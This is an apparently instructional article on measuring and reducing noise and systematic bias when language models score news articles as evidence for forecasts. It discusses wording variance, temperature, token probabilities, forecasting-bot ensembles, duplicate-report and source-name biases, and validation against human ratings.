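wording variance / W + call variance / (W × R)

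Take the jobs article's call variance of 0.8 and suppose that the wording variance is 0.5.

| Wordings | Calls per wording | Total calls | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.37 |

Averaging five calls, each with a different wording, works better than averaging twenty calls with one wording. For a fixed number of calls, the second term stays the same however the user divides the calls among wordings, so using more wordings always helps. The calls cost about the same, but somebody has to write the wordings and check that they mean the same thing. For the example prompt, one could list the scale from -5 up instead of from +5 down, change the order of the instructions or replace words with synonyms. The likelihood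 ratios attached to each point have to stay the same, because changing them would change the question.

Part of the wording effect may be a constant shift. If one wording adds half a point to every article's score, it leaves the ranking unchanged but distorts the likelihood ratios. Using the same set of wordings for every article cancels such shifts when articles are compared, while giving each article a different wording would turn the shifts into extra noise.

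In the experiment with 58 wordings, the correlation with the expert's ratings ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 even among wordings with the same meaning. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* concludes that averaging over equivalent or similar wordings was a good strategy for every model tested. A user without trusted ratings can't tell which wording is best, so averaging also guards against picking a bad one. It makes missing scores less likely too, because if a model answers one wording with an essay, the other wordings can still produce a score.

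A user can estimate the size of the wording effect by scoring some articles several times with each of several wordings. The variance between the wordings' averages overestimates the effect, because each average still contains call noise. Suppose the averages of four calls have a variance of 0.70 between wordings. If the noise variance of a single call is about 0.8, call noise accounts for about 0.8 / 4 = 0.20 of that, and subtracting it leaves 0.50. With only two calls per wording, the uncorrected figure would be about 0.90. Without this correction, a model with noisy calls looks sensitive to wording even if it isn't.

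### Separating wording, order and call variation

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to models that pick the better of two answers. They start with two hypothetical judges that each pick answer A half the time. The first picks at random under every wording of the prompt, while the second always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the rest. Repeating the same prompt reveals the first judge's randomness, but only changing the wording reveals that the second judge depends on it.

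In the experiments, each wording presents the two answers in both orders, and the model judges each combination several times. A verdict can be the first candidate, the second, a tie or an invalid reply. The call component is the chance that two calls with the same wording and order return different verdicts. The wording component measures how much the verdict probabilities differ between wordings, after averaging over the two orders. The order component measures how much they differ between the two orders, after averaging over the wordings, and the interaction component measures how much the effect of order depends on the wording. The four components add up to the chance that two verdicts disagree when each comes from a randomly chosen wording and order.

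With few calls, the wording component comes out too high for the same reason as before. If there are K wordings and R calls for each combination of wording and order, the excess averages

(K - 1) / (2 × K × R) × call component

The simple calculation overstates agreement because it squares the observed share of each verdict. This pairs every call with every call, including itself, and a call always agrees with itself. Feng and colleagues remove the excess by counting only pairs of different calls, which requires at least two calls per combination.

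One test of the correction used byte-identical prompts with different labels, so the true wording component was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate for Qwen was 0.041 and the corrected one was -0.005. The correction can also change which model looks more sensitive to wording. On 50 items, the uncorrected estimates were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. After correction they were 0.005 and 0.018, so Gemma 3 was more sensitive. Most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was call noise, which made up 76% of its total disagreement.

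In their main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 items under 48 wordings, in both orders, four times each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the call component from 0.354 to 0.006, while the corrected wording component rose 4.8-fold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The interval for this increase, allowing for call noise, is 3.3-fold to 8.5-fold.

The uncorrected estimate did not show the change, because it was 0.055 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, it was made up of 0.011 plus an excess of 47/384 × 0.354 = 0.043. At temperature 0, there was almost no excess. A simpler check, comparing single calls with different wordings, would have been even more misleading, because agreement rose from 57% to 71%, which made the model seem less sensitive to wording.

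Feng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two wordings under which the model leans in opposite directions. Say it picks answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. At temperature 1, the wording component is 0.02 and the call component 0.48. At temperature 0, the model always returns its most likely verdict, so it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. The wording component is now 0.50 and the call component 0, although the model's preferences have not changed. In the same way, a model scoring the jobs article might lean slightly towards +3 under one wording and +2 under another. At temperature 1, its scores would average about 2.5 under both wordings. At temperature 0, it would return +3 every time under the first and +2 every time under the second.

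The finding is well supported for this type of task. The wording component rose within each of the four kinds of rewording, which changed words, syntax, the flow of the text or the order of clauses. It also rose in a repeat of the experiment and on 320 new items and 24 new wordings. A second model, Gemma4-31B, showed the same pattern with a smaller increase of 0.014.

Low temperatures can still be a good choice. Qwen's votes were closer to the correct answers at temperature 0, with a squared error of 0.34 against 0.49 at temperature 1, while Gemma's error barely changed. But repeating one wording at temperature 0 costs money and adds almost no new information, so nearly every extra call should use a new wording.

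The verdicts in these experiments are categorical comparisons, and Feng and colleagues leave continuous scores to future work. Their measure treats all disagreements alike, so on an evidence scale, it would count +2 against +3 as the same disagreement as -5 against +5. The order component has no direct equivalent when a model reads one article. Splitting the variance and correcting for a small number of calls also work for numerical scores, but the 4.8-fold increase may not apply to them.

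Voting on categories can also produce ties, a problem that averaging avoids. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer on 60% of calls. If a user makes four calls and abstains when they split two to two, the vote is correct only 48% of the time, because 35% of the votes are ties. Feng and colleagues found that a four-call vote under a similar rule was sometimes less accurate than one call. Someone who uses scores to keep or discard articles should therefore average the scores before applying the threshold.

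### Reading the score from token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. If these are 60% for +3, 30% for +2 and 10% for +4, as in the earlier sampling example, the expected score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8. A user could calculate this from one call instead of averaging dozens.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared this method with ordinary averaging. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment from 1 to 4, prompting it to give only the score. They took the five most likely tokens at the score's position, kept the valid scores, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated the expected score. They made five calls per article. The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual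 articles, so the benchmark for each article was the average quality score of the department that submitted it.

The expected scores had the highest correlation with the benchmark in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but the gain over averaged scores from the usual prompt was small. The usual prompt, which let the model discuss the article before scoring it, did better than the short prompt when Thelwall and Yang used only the short prompt's most likely score. Using the probabilities therefore more than made up for the weaker prompt. Averaging many calls that include reasoning might do better still, but they did not test this because of the cost.

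Asking the model to state a percentage for each score worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for scores of 1 to 4. For articles with that list, the model's most likely score was a 3 more than 90% of the time, although the list gave a 3 only a 40% chance. A user who asks "how likely are you to give this article +3?" will probably get a similarly generic answer.

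Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested expected scores by measuring how often a model's scores for two chatbot replies conflicted with its verdict when it compared the replies directly. TrustJudge has the model score each reply out of 100, takes the expected value and converts it to a five-point scale.

| Judge | Ordinary 5-point score | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
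| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 58.8% | 49.3% |

Part of this improvement may come from how Wang and colleagues count conflicts. They treat two equal scores as conflicting with any verdict that prefers one reply, and whole-number scores tie far more often than expected scores. G-Eval, an older method that also uses token probabilities, already cut Llama 3.1 70B's conflict rate to 15.8%, so most of the gain came from using the probabilities at all. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, still gave conflicting results on nearly half of the pairs.

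Anyone copying the method should avoid the scoring formula as printed, because it exponentiates the probabilities themselves. If a model gives 90% to a score of 5 and 10% to a score of 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, the expected score is 4.9, but the printed formula gives about 3.5. Dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities, as Thelwall and Yang do, gives the correct result.

Token probabilities have several other limits for evidence scores:

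- A scale from -5 to +5 has eleven points, so a list of five tokens can leave some out.
- Many models write the sign and the digit as separate tokens. After the model has drawn a plus sign, the probabilities for the digit cover only positive scores, which would hide a second peak at -3. Using letters, or numbers from 0 to 10, avoids this but may change the judgements.
- If the model reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning that it happened to write. Reasoning that ends in "about four times as likely" makes +3 almost certain, so the expected score is hardly better than the score itself, and the user still has to average several calls.
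- The probabilities can differ between identical calls. In one of Thelwall and Yang's examples, the probability of a 4 was 18% on two calls and 8% on two others with exactly the same reply.

Token probabilities, which some services do not provide, reduce call noise but not the wording effect. Feng and colleagues applied TrustJudge's method for comparing two answers and found that most of the remaining disagreement between wordings was systematic, and doubling the calls barely changed it. A user with token probabilities should therefore make one call with each of several wordings and average the expected scores.

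### How forecasting bots use repeated calls

People who build forecasting bots are the best-documented users of repeated calls. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for these bots and surveys their builders. The bots average forecasts rather than evidence scores, but their builders also have to decide how many calls to make.

The winner in the last quarter of 2024, pgodzinai, ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times with the same prompt, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. Among the winners who answered that quarter's survey, 76% repeated calls and took a mean or median. Panshul42, listed as the winner in the second quarter of 2025 in Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), made five final forecasts with three models. Metaculus' own bots also forecast five times per question.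 In the survey for the second quarter of 2025, bots that aggregated several forecasts scored on average 1,799 points more than those that did not (95% confidence interval 1,017 to 2,582). The winner scored 6,256 points on the same measure. Only 19 bot makers answered, and those who aggregated may have built better bots in other ways.

Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 aggregated their forecasts. It recommends three to seven varied runs across different companies' models. Winners made about 28 calls per question and the others about 7, but these counts include calls used for research and criticism, so they do not show that 28 forecasts are better than 7. Having one model play several characters, such as an economist and a sceptic, added little or nothing in a few small tests.

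The newest survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, covers the spring 2026 tournament and found no such benefit. A bot's score had a correlation of -0.19 with aggregating forecasts, -0.10 with using more than one model, and +0.20 with the number of calls. With about 41 bots, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. If most bot makers now aggregate, the survey compares them with a small and perhaps unusual group. The surveys show that aggregating is common among winners, but not how much it helps or where the benefit stops, so the variance formula is a better guide to the number of calls.

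Bot makers' comments partly match the formula. One called a single run of a strong model "too volatile" and estimated that one run of OpenAI's o1 was worth two or three runs of the cheaper o4-mini. The same person complained that taking the median made forecasts less precise.

Mixing models can remove errors specific to one model, just as mixing wordings can for errors specific to one wording. But a weak model can make the average worse. If two models have independent errors with variances a and b, their average has variance (a + b)/4. This is lower than a, the better model's variance, only if b is less than 3a. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, b has to be even lower for the second model to help. Metaculus found a similar result when it took the median forecast of its top bots on 280 questions in late 2024. The best bot did better alone (29.0) than the top four together (25.0)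 or the top ten (26.3). In the previous quarter, when the top bots were closer in skill, the team of ten had done best.

For evidence scores, models also need to use the scale in the same way. If one gives +4 where another gives +2, a failed call from either shifts the average. Before mixing models, a user should have each one score the same set of articles and correct for consistent differences. For most users, it is simpler to start with several wordings and one good model.

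### When to stop

The number of calls should depend on how precise the score has to be. On the two-deciban scale, a standard error of 0.5 points is one deciban, roughly the smallest difference in evidence that Good thought people could perceive. With a prior of 30% and a score of 2.6, the forecast is 59%. Lowering the score by 0.5 changes the forecast to 53%, and raising it by 0.5 changes the forecast to 64%. A user who only wants to discard weak articles can accept a larger error.

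If every call uses a new wording, the number of calls needed is the sum of the wording variance and the call variance, divided by the square of the target. The numbers below use the variances of 0.5 and 0.8 and an invented price of half a cent per call.

| Target standard error | Calls with one wording | Calls with a new wording each time | Cost per article with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 1 cent |
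| 0.75 | 13 | 3 | 1.5 cents |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 6 | 3 cents |
| 0.25 | Impossible | 21 | 10.5 cents |

Few people will write 21 wordings. Rotating through five is enough for a target standard error of 0.5, again with six calls, but with five wordings the standard error can't fall below 0.32 however many calls the user makes. For a PROPHET question with 560 articles, scoring them all would cost $16.80 at a target of 0.5 and $58.80 at a target of 0.25.

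These figures assume that every article is equally noisy, which is unlikely. A better rule starts with five calls, one for each of five wordings, and adds more only where the scores disagree. The variance of the five scores then includes both call noise and the wording effect. It is a rough estimate, though, and five identical scores would suggest an error of zero. The user can correct for this by averaging it with the typical variance from a pilot test on other articles, here 1.3. The steps are:

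1. Make five calls with five wordings and calculate the variance of the scores.
2. Average that variance with the typical one from the pilot.
3. Divide the result by the square of the target standard error to get the number of calls needed.
4. If the number is five or less, stop. If it is more than five but within the budget, make the remaining calls, with new wordings if possible.
5. If it exceeds the budget, stop and read the replies.

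Suppose the target is 0.5 and the budget is ten calls, or 5 cents, per article. If the first five scores are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2, their variance is 0.8. Averaging that with 1.3 gives 1.05, and the rule gives 4.2 calls, so the user stops at five. If the variance is 2.0, the rule gives seven calls, so the user makes two more. If the scores are 3, 3, -3, 3 and -3, the variance is 10.8 and the rule gives 25 calls, which exceeds the budget. Reading two of the replies is then cheaper than buying twenty more, and more likely to reveal what went wrong.

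The rule for how many calls to make depends only on the spread of the scores. A user who keeps calling the model until the average looks right or passes a threshold will bias the result towards what they expected.

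## Finding systematic errors that averaging leaves

Scores averaged over many calls and wordings can still be wrong if they all err in the same direction. A model that mistakes rumours for facts will probably do so under all five wordings, and the scores will agree closely. To find such an error, a user has to change something in the prompt, knowing how the score should respond, and check whether it does.

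### Reversal, neutral-article and substitution tests

The reversal test swaps the two answers. The original question asks whether the bank will cut its rate in March, and the reversed one asks whether it will hold or raise the rate. Each score should change sign and keep its size, because evidence for a cut is equally strong evidence against no cut. Suppose four articles get these average scores:

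| Article | Original question | Reversed question | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak jobs figures | 2.6 | -1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Jump in inflation | -2.3 | 3.7 | -3.0 | 0.7 |
| Guide to the committee's vote | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Cautious speech by a member | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Half the sum of the two scores is the model's lean towards "yes", regardless of what "yes" means. Here it is about 0.8 points for every article. Half the difference removes the lean, so the jobs report's score for a cut drops from 2.6 to 1.8. The lean adds up across articles, like the shift from a model update, and over ten articles it would multiply the odds of a cut by 40. If each average has a standard error of 0.40, the standard error of the lean for one article is 0.28, so it takes several articles to be sure of the lean.

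The correction needs no extra calls. The user asks the original question in half of the calls and the reversed question in the other half, then takes half the difference between the two average scores. But this can't remove an error that changes sign along with the question. For example, a gloomy feature about a town whose factory closed in 1998 has no news about the economy, but a model that scores gloom might give it +2 for a cut and -2 for no cut, and so pass the reversal test.

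The neutral-article test catches this error, because the feature should get 0 or "none". Other suitable neutral articles are the guide to the committee's vote and a profile of the bank's governor. The user should look at each score and not just the average, since a gloomy feature at +2 and a cheerful one at -2 average to 0. For the same reason, subtracting the average neutral score from every article helps only when the neutral articles all have roughly the same error.

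The substitution test changes only names, dates or order. These are invented results for the jobs article:

| Change | Correct effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.6 |
| Another publisher's name | None | 2.5 |
| All dates a week later, including those in the question | None | 2.7 |
| Unemployment before job growth | None | 1.4 |
| 88,000 new jobs instead of 12,000 | Lower score | 2.4 |

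The last row is needed because a model that returned 2.6 for everything would pass the tests in all the other rows. The model tested here fails the last test because its score barely falls when the worst figure in the article is removed.

A drop of 1.2 on one article after reordering could be chance, because the difference between two averages of five calls has a standard error of 0.57. Reordering 50 articles in the same way reduces the standard error of the average score change to 0.08. Rises and falls can cancel in that average, so it also helps to calculate the average size of the score changes, ignoring their signs. Call noise alone would make that about 0.45 points here, so only a clearly larger figure suggests that the order mattered.

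### Repeated reports

Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him more evidence than the second copy does, as *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) points out, but less than two independent reports would.

News searches return many such copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) matched 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies had no partner in it. Of the 150 matched pairs the team labelled, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login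 pages.

The team then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports, and asked them whether each claim was true. Copies had identical text and, unless otherwise noted in the table, came from different invented outlets. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

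| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies, one outlet | 3 copies with one-source note | 10 copies with one-source note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

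The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a single report is not necessarily a mistake. But a model should not become more likely to accept a claim after seeing the same text again. Three copies changed Llama 3.2's verdict from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims, and from true to false on none.

The stronger models look less affected, but this is partly because of how the question was asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after one report, so its acceptance rate could hardly rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 0.64 to 0.76 was not statistically significant. But when Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies of the report, so limiting the answers to true and false had hidden much of the effect.

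The one-source note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. A model that used this information correctly would return to its acceptance rate for a single report, but none did so consistently. Llama 3.2 and phi4 showed no significant change. Pro rejected every false claim but also every true claim about invented people, which suggests that it treated the note as a warning about the story. A plain table listing each report's outlet and original source worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 (0.42) and Flash (0.49), but neither affected phi4.

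Users can run the same test on any prompt that contains several articles by showing the jobs report once, then three times under different outlets' names, and checking that the score hardly rises. The test should include three copies, not only ten, because Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies (0.44 and 0.50) than after three.

Newer models can discount shared sources almost perfectly when the prompt tells them how far the reports depend on one another. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, so it was worth 2.7 decibans. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 8.1 decibans if their errors are independent and only 2.7 if they are copies. At two intermediate levels of dependence, the three together are worth 1.70 and 1.27 times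 as much as a single report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them within 0.002 of these values. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64 and 2.18, and it counted three copies as 2.91 reports.

Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy, but it can make the answers less accurate. The instruction moved Haiku's answers closer to the correct probability when the reports were copies, and about as much further away when the errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed it almost exactly, so with independent errors they discarded good evidence, and their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. These results show that the best models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can work out which stories share a source, and few news prompts can specify how dependent the articles are.

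How a model treats shared sources also depends on how the evidence is laid out. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) had 13 models choose between conflicting reports. When two speakers drew on separate observations instead of relaying the same one, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 percentage points. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the quality of the evidence and the sources' records, the same change shifted its choices by 0.7 points.

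The more dependable remedy is to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed the models one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 0.57 to 0.09, and Llama 3.2's fell from 0.56 to 0.07. These figures overstate the method's benefit, since the same software had found the groups. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too.

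The main difficulty is finding the copies. Text matching linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second check, which looks for names and figures missing from the earlier article, caught 91% of phi4's rewordings. It recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details. Users who score each article alone still need to find the copies when they combine the scores.

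### Source names

Under the example prompt, the model must assume that the article's factual claims are true and rate credibility separately, so the publisher's name should not affect the score. Published tests have had conflicting results on whether names affect scores in practice.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets. The models also chose among real articles about 3,855 events, with three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes strengthened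 it.

*The Corroboration Illusion* reports that publisher labels had almost no effect on a small model's forecasts. The same fabricated articles moved its probabilities by an average of 0.215 under the names of major wire services, 0.212 under obscure websites and 0.214 under the outlets that appeared most often in the news archive. Running the forecaster again without these articles moved a typical forecast by 0.06 and moved 12% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other, so nobody could detect a label effect this small on a single question. But the averages cover 500 questions, so if the noise was similar in all the runs, a consistent difference of even 0.01 would probably have shown up.

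The conflict is more likely due to the task than to model size. Although Khan and colleagues found weaker preferences in smaller models, they list Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used, among the models with stronger preferences. When two articles have the same content, they differ only in the outlet's name, so a slight preference can decide nearly every pair. In a forecast, the same preference would move the probability only slightly. Judging journalistic standards also partly involves judging the outlet, unlike forecasting a rate cut. The forecaster also worked from summaries of the articles, which may have left out the publisher.

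Other results fit this explanation. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 models chose between conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and eleven favored facts attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users. Metales and colleagues instead asked for a verdict on one claim at a time, and replacing the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News did not raise acceptance for any model. When all three outlets carried identical text, using the real names lowered phi4's acceptance from 0.90 to 0.55, perhaps because the model treated matching text from rival outlets as suspicious. A direct test of the explanation would give one model both tasks with the same source labels.

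Repetition can also override a model's preference between sources. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, showing a social media user's version twice was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government's version. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition usually weakened this effect but didn't restore the original preference. Fine-tuning, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79% in one small model, but few people who score news will retrain a model.

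A user can test for source effects by scoring the same articles with a news agency's name, an unknown website's name and no name. Asking the model which source it trusts can't replace this test, because its answer may not match how it treats the sources' claims. Zhang and colleagues had models identify which of two sources had the better record and choose between the sources' claims, then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change which claims it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always changed its choice after the swap.

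If the publisher's name affects the scores, the simplest remedy is to delete it before scoring and rate credibility in a separate call. This works less well when the article mentions its own outlet or has a recognisable style. Deleting the name can also remove useful context, for example when the publisher is the statistics office that produced the figures.

### Rumours, recent news and drifting definitions

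Some errors come from how a model reads the article's content. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 forecasting questions, first without news and then with up to ten short extracts from articles. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven questions. The paper's examples of errors are more useful than its averages, though some do not support the conclusions the paper draws from them.

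The example of a rumour concerns whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, which did not happen. The probability of yes rose from 0.12 without news to 0.42 with headlines about a possible further increase. According to the main text, the answer changed to yes, but the full reply in the appendix still ends in no. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5, or between +3 and +4 on the two-deciban scale. That seems too much for speculation, but some of the articles also reported that tariffs had already reached 145%, which was real evidence.

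A user can test for this error with three versions of one story. In the first, the governor announces that the bank will cut in March. In the second, two unnamed officials expect a cut, and in the third, a columnist thinks a cut is likely. Scores of +5, +2 and 0 would be reasonable, while +5, +4 and +4 would mean that the model treats rumours almost as facts. The example prompt may encourage this by telling the model to assume that the article's factual claims are true. Adding the sentence "If the article reports a rumour or a prediction, assume only that someone made it" would help, but not when the reporter has stated the rumour as fact.

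Karkar and Chopra's example of recency bias, meaning too much weight on the latest news, is weaker. A model gave the S&P 500 a 34% chance of being above 6,050 on 13 June without news and a 54% chance with it. The index fell short, but one outcome doesn't show that 54% was a bad forecast. Without news, the model lacked the index's current level, and its reasoning included a probability of 50% to 65% for the case where the index had already reached 6,000. The articles reported that it was at about that level.

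Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about order, because they varied when an event happened separately from where it appeared in the prompt. Changing only the position shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut the Qwen model's order effect from 42 points to 16, so a small change in layout can alter the result of this test. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found order effects in twelve models, though they used reasoning problems rather than news. Scoring each article separately removes the effect of article order, and averaging over two arrangements of the paragraphs reduces the effect of order within an article. Neither method corrects a model that gives too much weight to recent events wherever they appear. Changing only an article's date doesn't cleanly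 test for this bias, because older news may actually be weaker evidence.

In Karkar and Chopra's clearest example, the question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym. The model started answering about the trucking show instead, and its probability of yes fell from 0.58 to 0.35, although the correct answer was yes. With the central bank question, the model could similarly count an article about a commercial bank cutting its mortgage rate in March, which should get "none". Writing out names and resolution rules in full prevents most such mistakes, and having the model name the event in the article before scoring it makes the rest easier to spot.

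A model may also understand an article correctly and still treat it as strong evidence just because it is on topic. *The Corroboration Illusion* suggests this explanation for some bad forecasts that its small models made from genuine news, but gives only a few cases. A user can check for this by scoring several on-topic articles that add almost nothing, such as one in which an economist repeats last month's view. If these get +3, the anchors on the scale aren't working. Adding an example of a +1 article to the prompt may help, but the model may then score everything that resembles the example as +1.

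### Differences between models

Different models can disagree about the same news even when each is consistent. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024), Zhou, Ni and colleagues had 23 older models score 24 news items from -10 (bad for the company) to +10 (good), changing only the company's name. They used the names of 600 companies on the Chinese stock market. The average variance of the scores for one item ranged from 0.60 for GLM-4 to 28.1 for Baichuan2-7B, equivalent to standard deviations of 0.8 and 5.3 points.

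Some of this variation could be legitimate, since the same news can matter more to one company than to another. Zhou and colleagues expressed amounts of money as proportions to allow for differences in company size, and the scores had almost no correlation with companies' market values. Some of the variation could also be noise between repeated calls. Replacing the companies' names reduced the variance from 14.0 to 1.2 for Xuanyuan2-6B but only from 28.1 to 12.7 for Baichuan2-7B, and GLM-4's rose slightly to 0.71. If the replacement made the prompts identical, the remaining variance was noise, which would account for nearly half of Baichuan2-7B's original variance and all of GLM-4's.

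Asking for reasoning before the score halved the variance for Baichuan2-7B but raised GLM-4's from 0.60 to 5.38. Training on financial texts didn't guarantee steadier scores. FinQwen, a financial version of Qwen-14B, had a variance of 9.4, compared with 1.2 for the original.

The models also differed on five items that combined good and bad news. GPT-4 scored all five as positive, while GPT-3.5 scored only one as positive. All these models are now obsolete, so the figures can't be applied to current ones, but the test still works. Anyone who mixes models already has each one score the same articles, to correct for consistent differences. That correction won't help if the models differ on which articles favour a cut, so it also helps to compare their scores for each article and then to read the articles with the largest gaps.

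## Checking that the score measures support

All the tests so far compare a model's scores with one another. A model can pass them all and still misjudge how much a weak jobs report matters, so a user also needs to check the scores against a standard from outside the model. That standard can be people's ratings, evidence whose strength is already known, changes in human forecasts, or actual outcomes, though each has a weakness.

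### Stable scores that disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people and two small models rated the same 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model rated every answer three times with the same instructions.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score on all three calls | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
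| Average distance from the human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human rating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The steadier model was less accurate. Averaging more calls would barely have helped it, because noise only multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If LLaMA's scores had a reliability of 0.99, averaging infinitely many calls would raise the correlation from 0.275 to 0.276. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the leniency but leave the correlation unchanged. On mathematics questions the correlation was 0.026, so the scores there were almost unrelated to people's judgments of how good the answers were.

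Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. But both judges are small, old models, and the answers came from an even smaller one, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) found a narrower gap between how consistent the scores were and how well they matched the official labels. Three models scored 996 school science answers three times each. The averaged scores had intraclass correlations of 0.977 to 0.992, but their correlations with the official labels of correct and incorrect were only 0.56 to 0.63. Part of that difference arises because a graded score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no label. The chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one avoids this problem, and it was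 0.87 to 0.91. DeepSeek was the steadiest model, repeating its exact score 72% of the time. GPT did so only 36% of the time, but its scores matched the labels slightly better.

### Human ratings of support

The obvious standard for an evidence score is the judgement of people who read the same article. How much they agree with each other depends on how much they have to infer.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether a quotation supported a clinical claim fully, partly or not at all. They agreed on 91% of 70 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, which can be read like Krippendorff's alpha. The model judge agreed with the two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.86 and 0.81). The task was easy, though, because the annotators had the claim and the quotation side by side.

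Agreement was lower for news. For *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), annotators decided whether Czech news reports supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and reached an alpha of 0.56. In *VeriTrail* (2025), which also used news, alpha fell to 0.38 for claims where at least one annotator felt unsure. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), pairs of annotators marked the claims and the evidence in 30 scientific papers. Kappa was 0.66 for the claims but 0.30 for the evidence, partly because several sentences could be equally good evidence for one claim.

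Scoring the jobs report requires more inference than any of these tasks because the article doesn't mention the bank's decision. Agreement between human raters is therefore likely to be closer to 0.4 than to 0.85.

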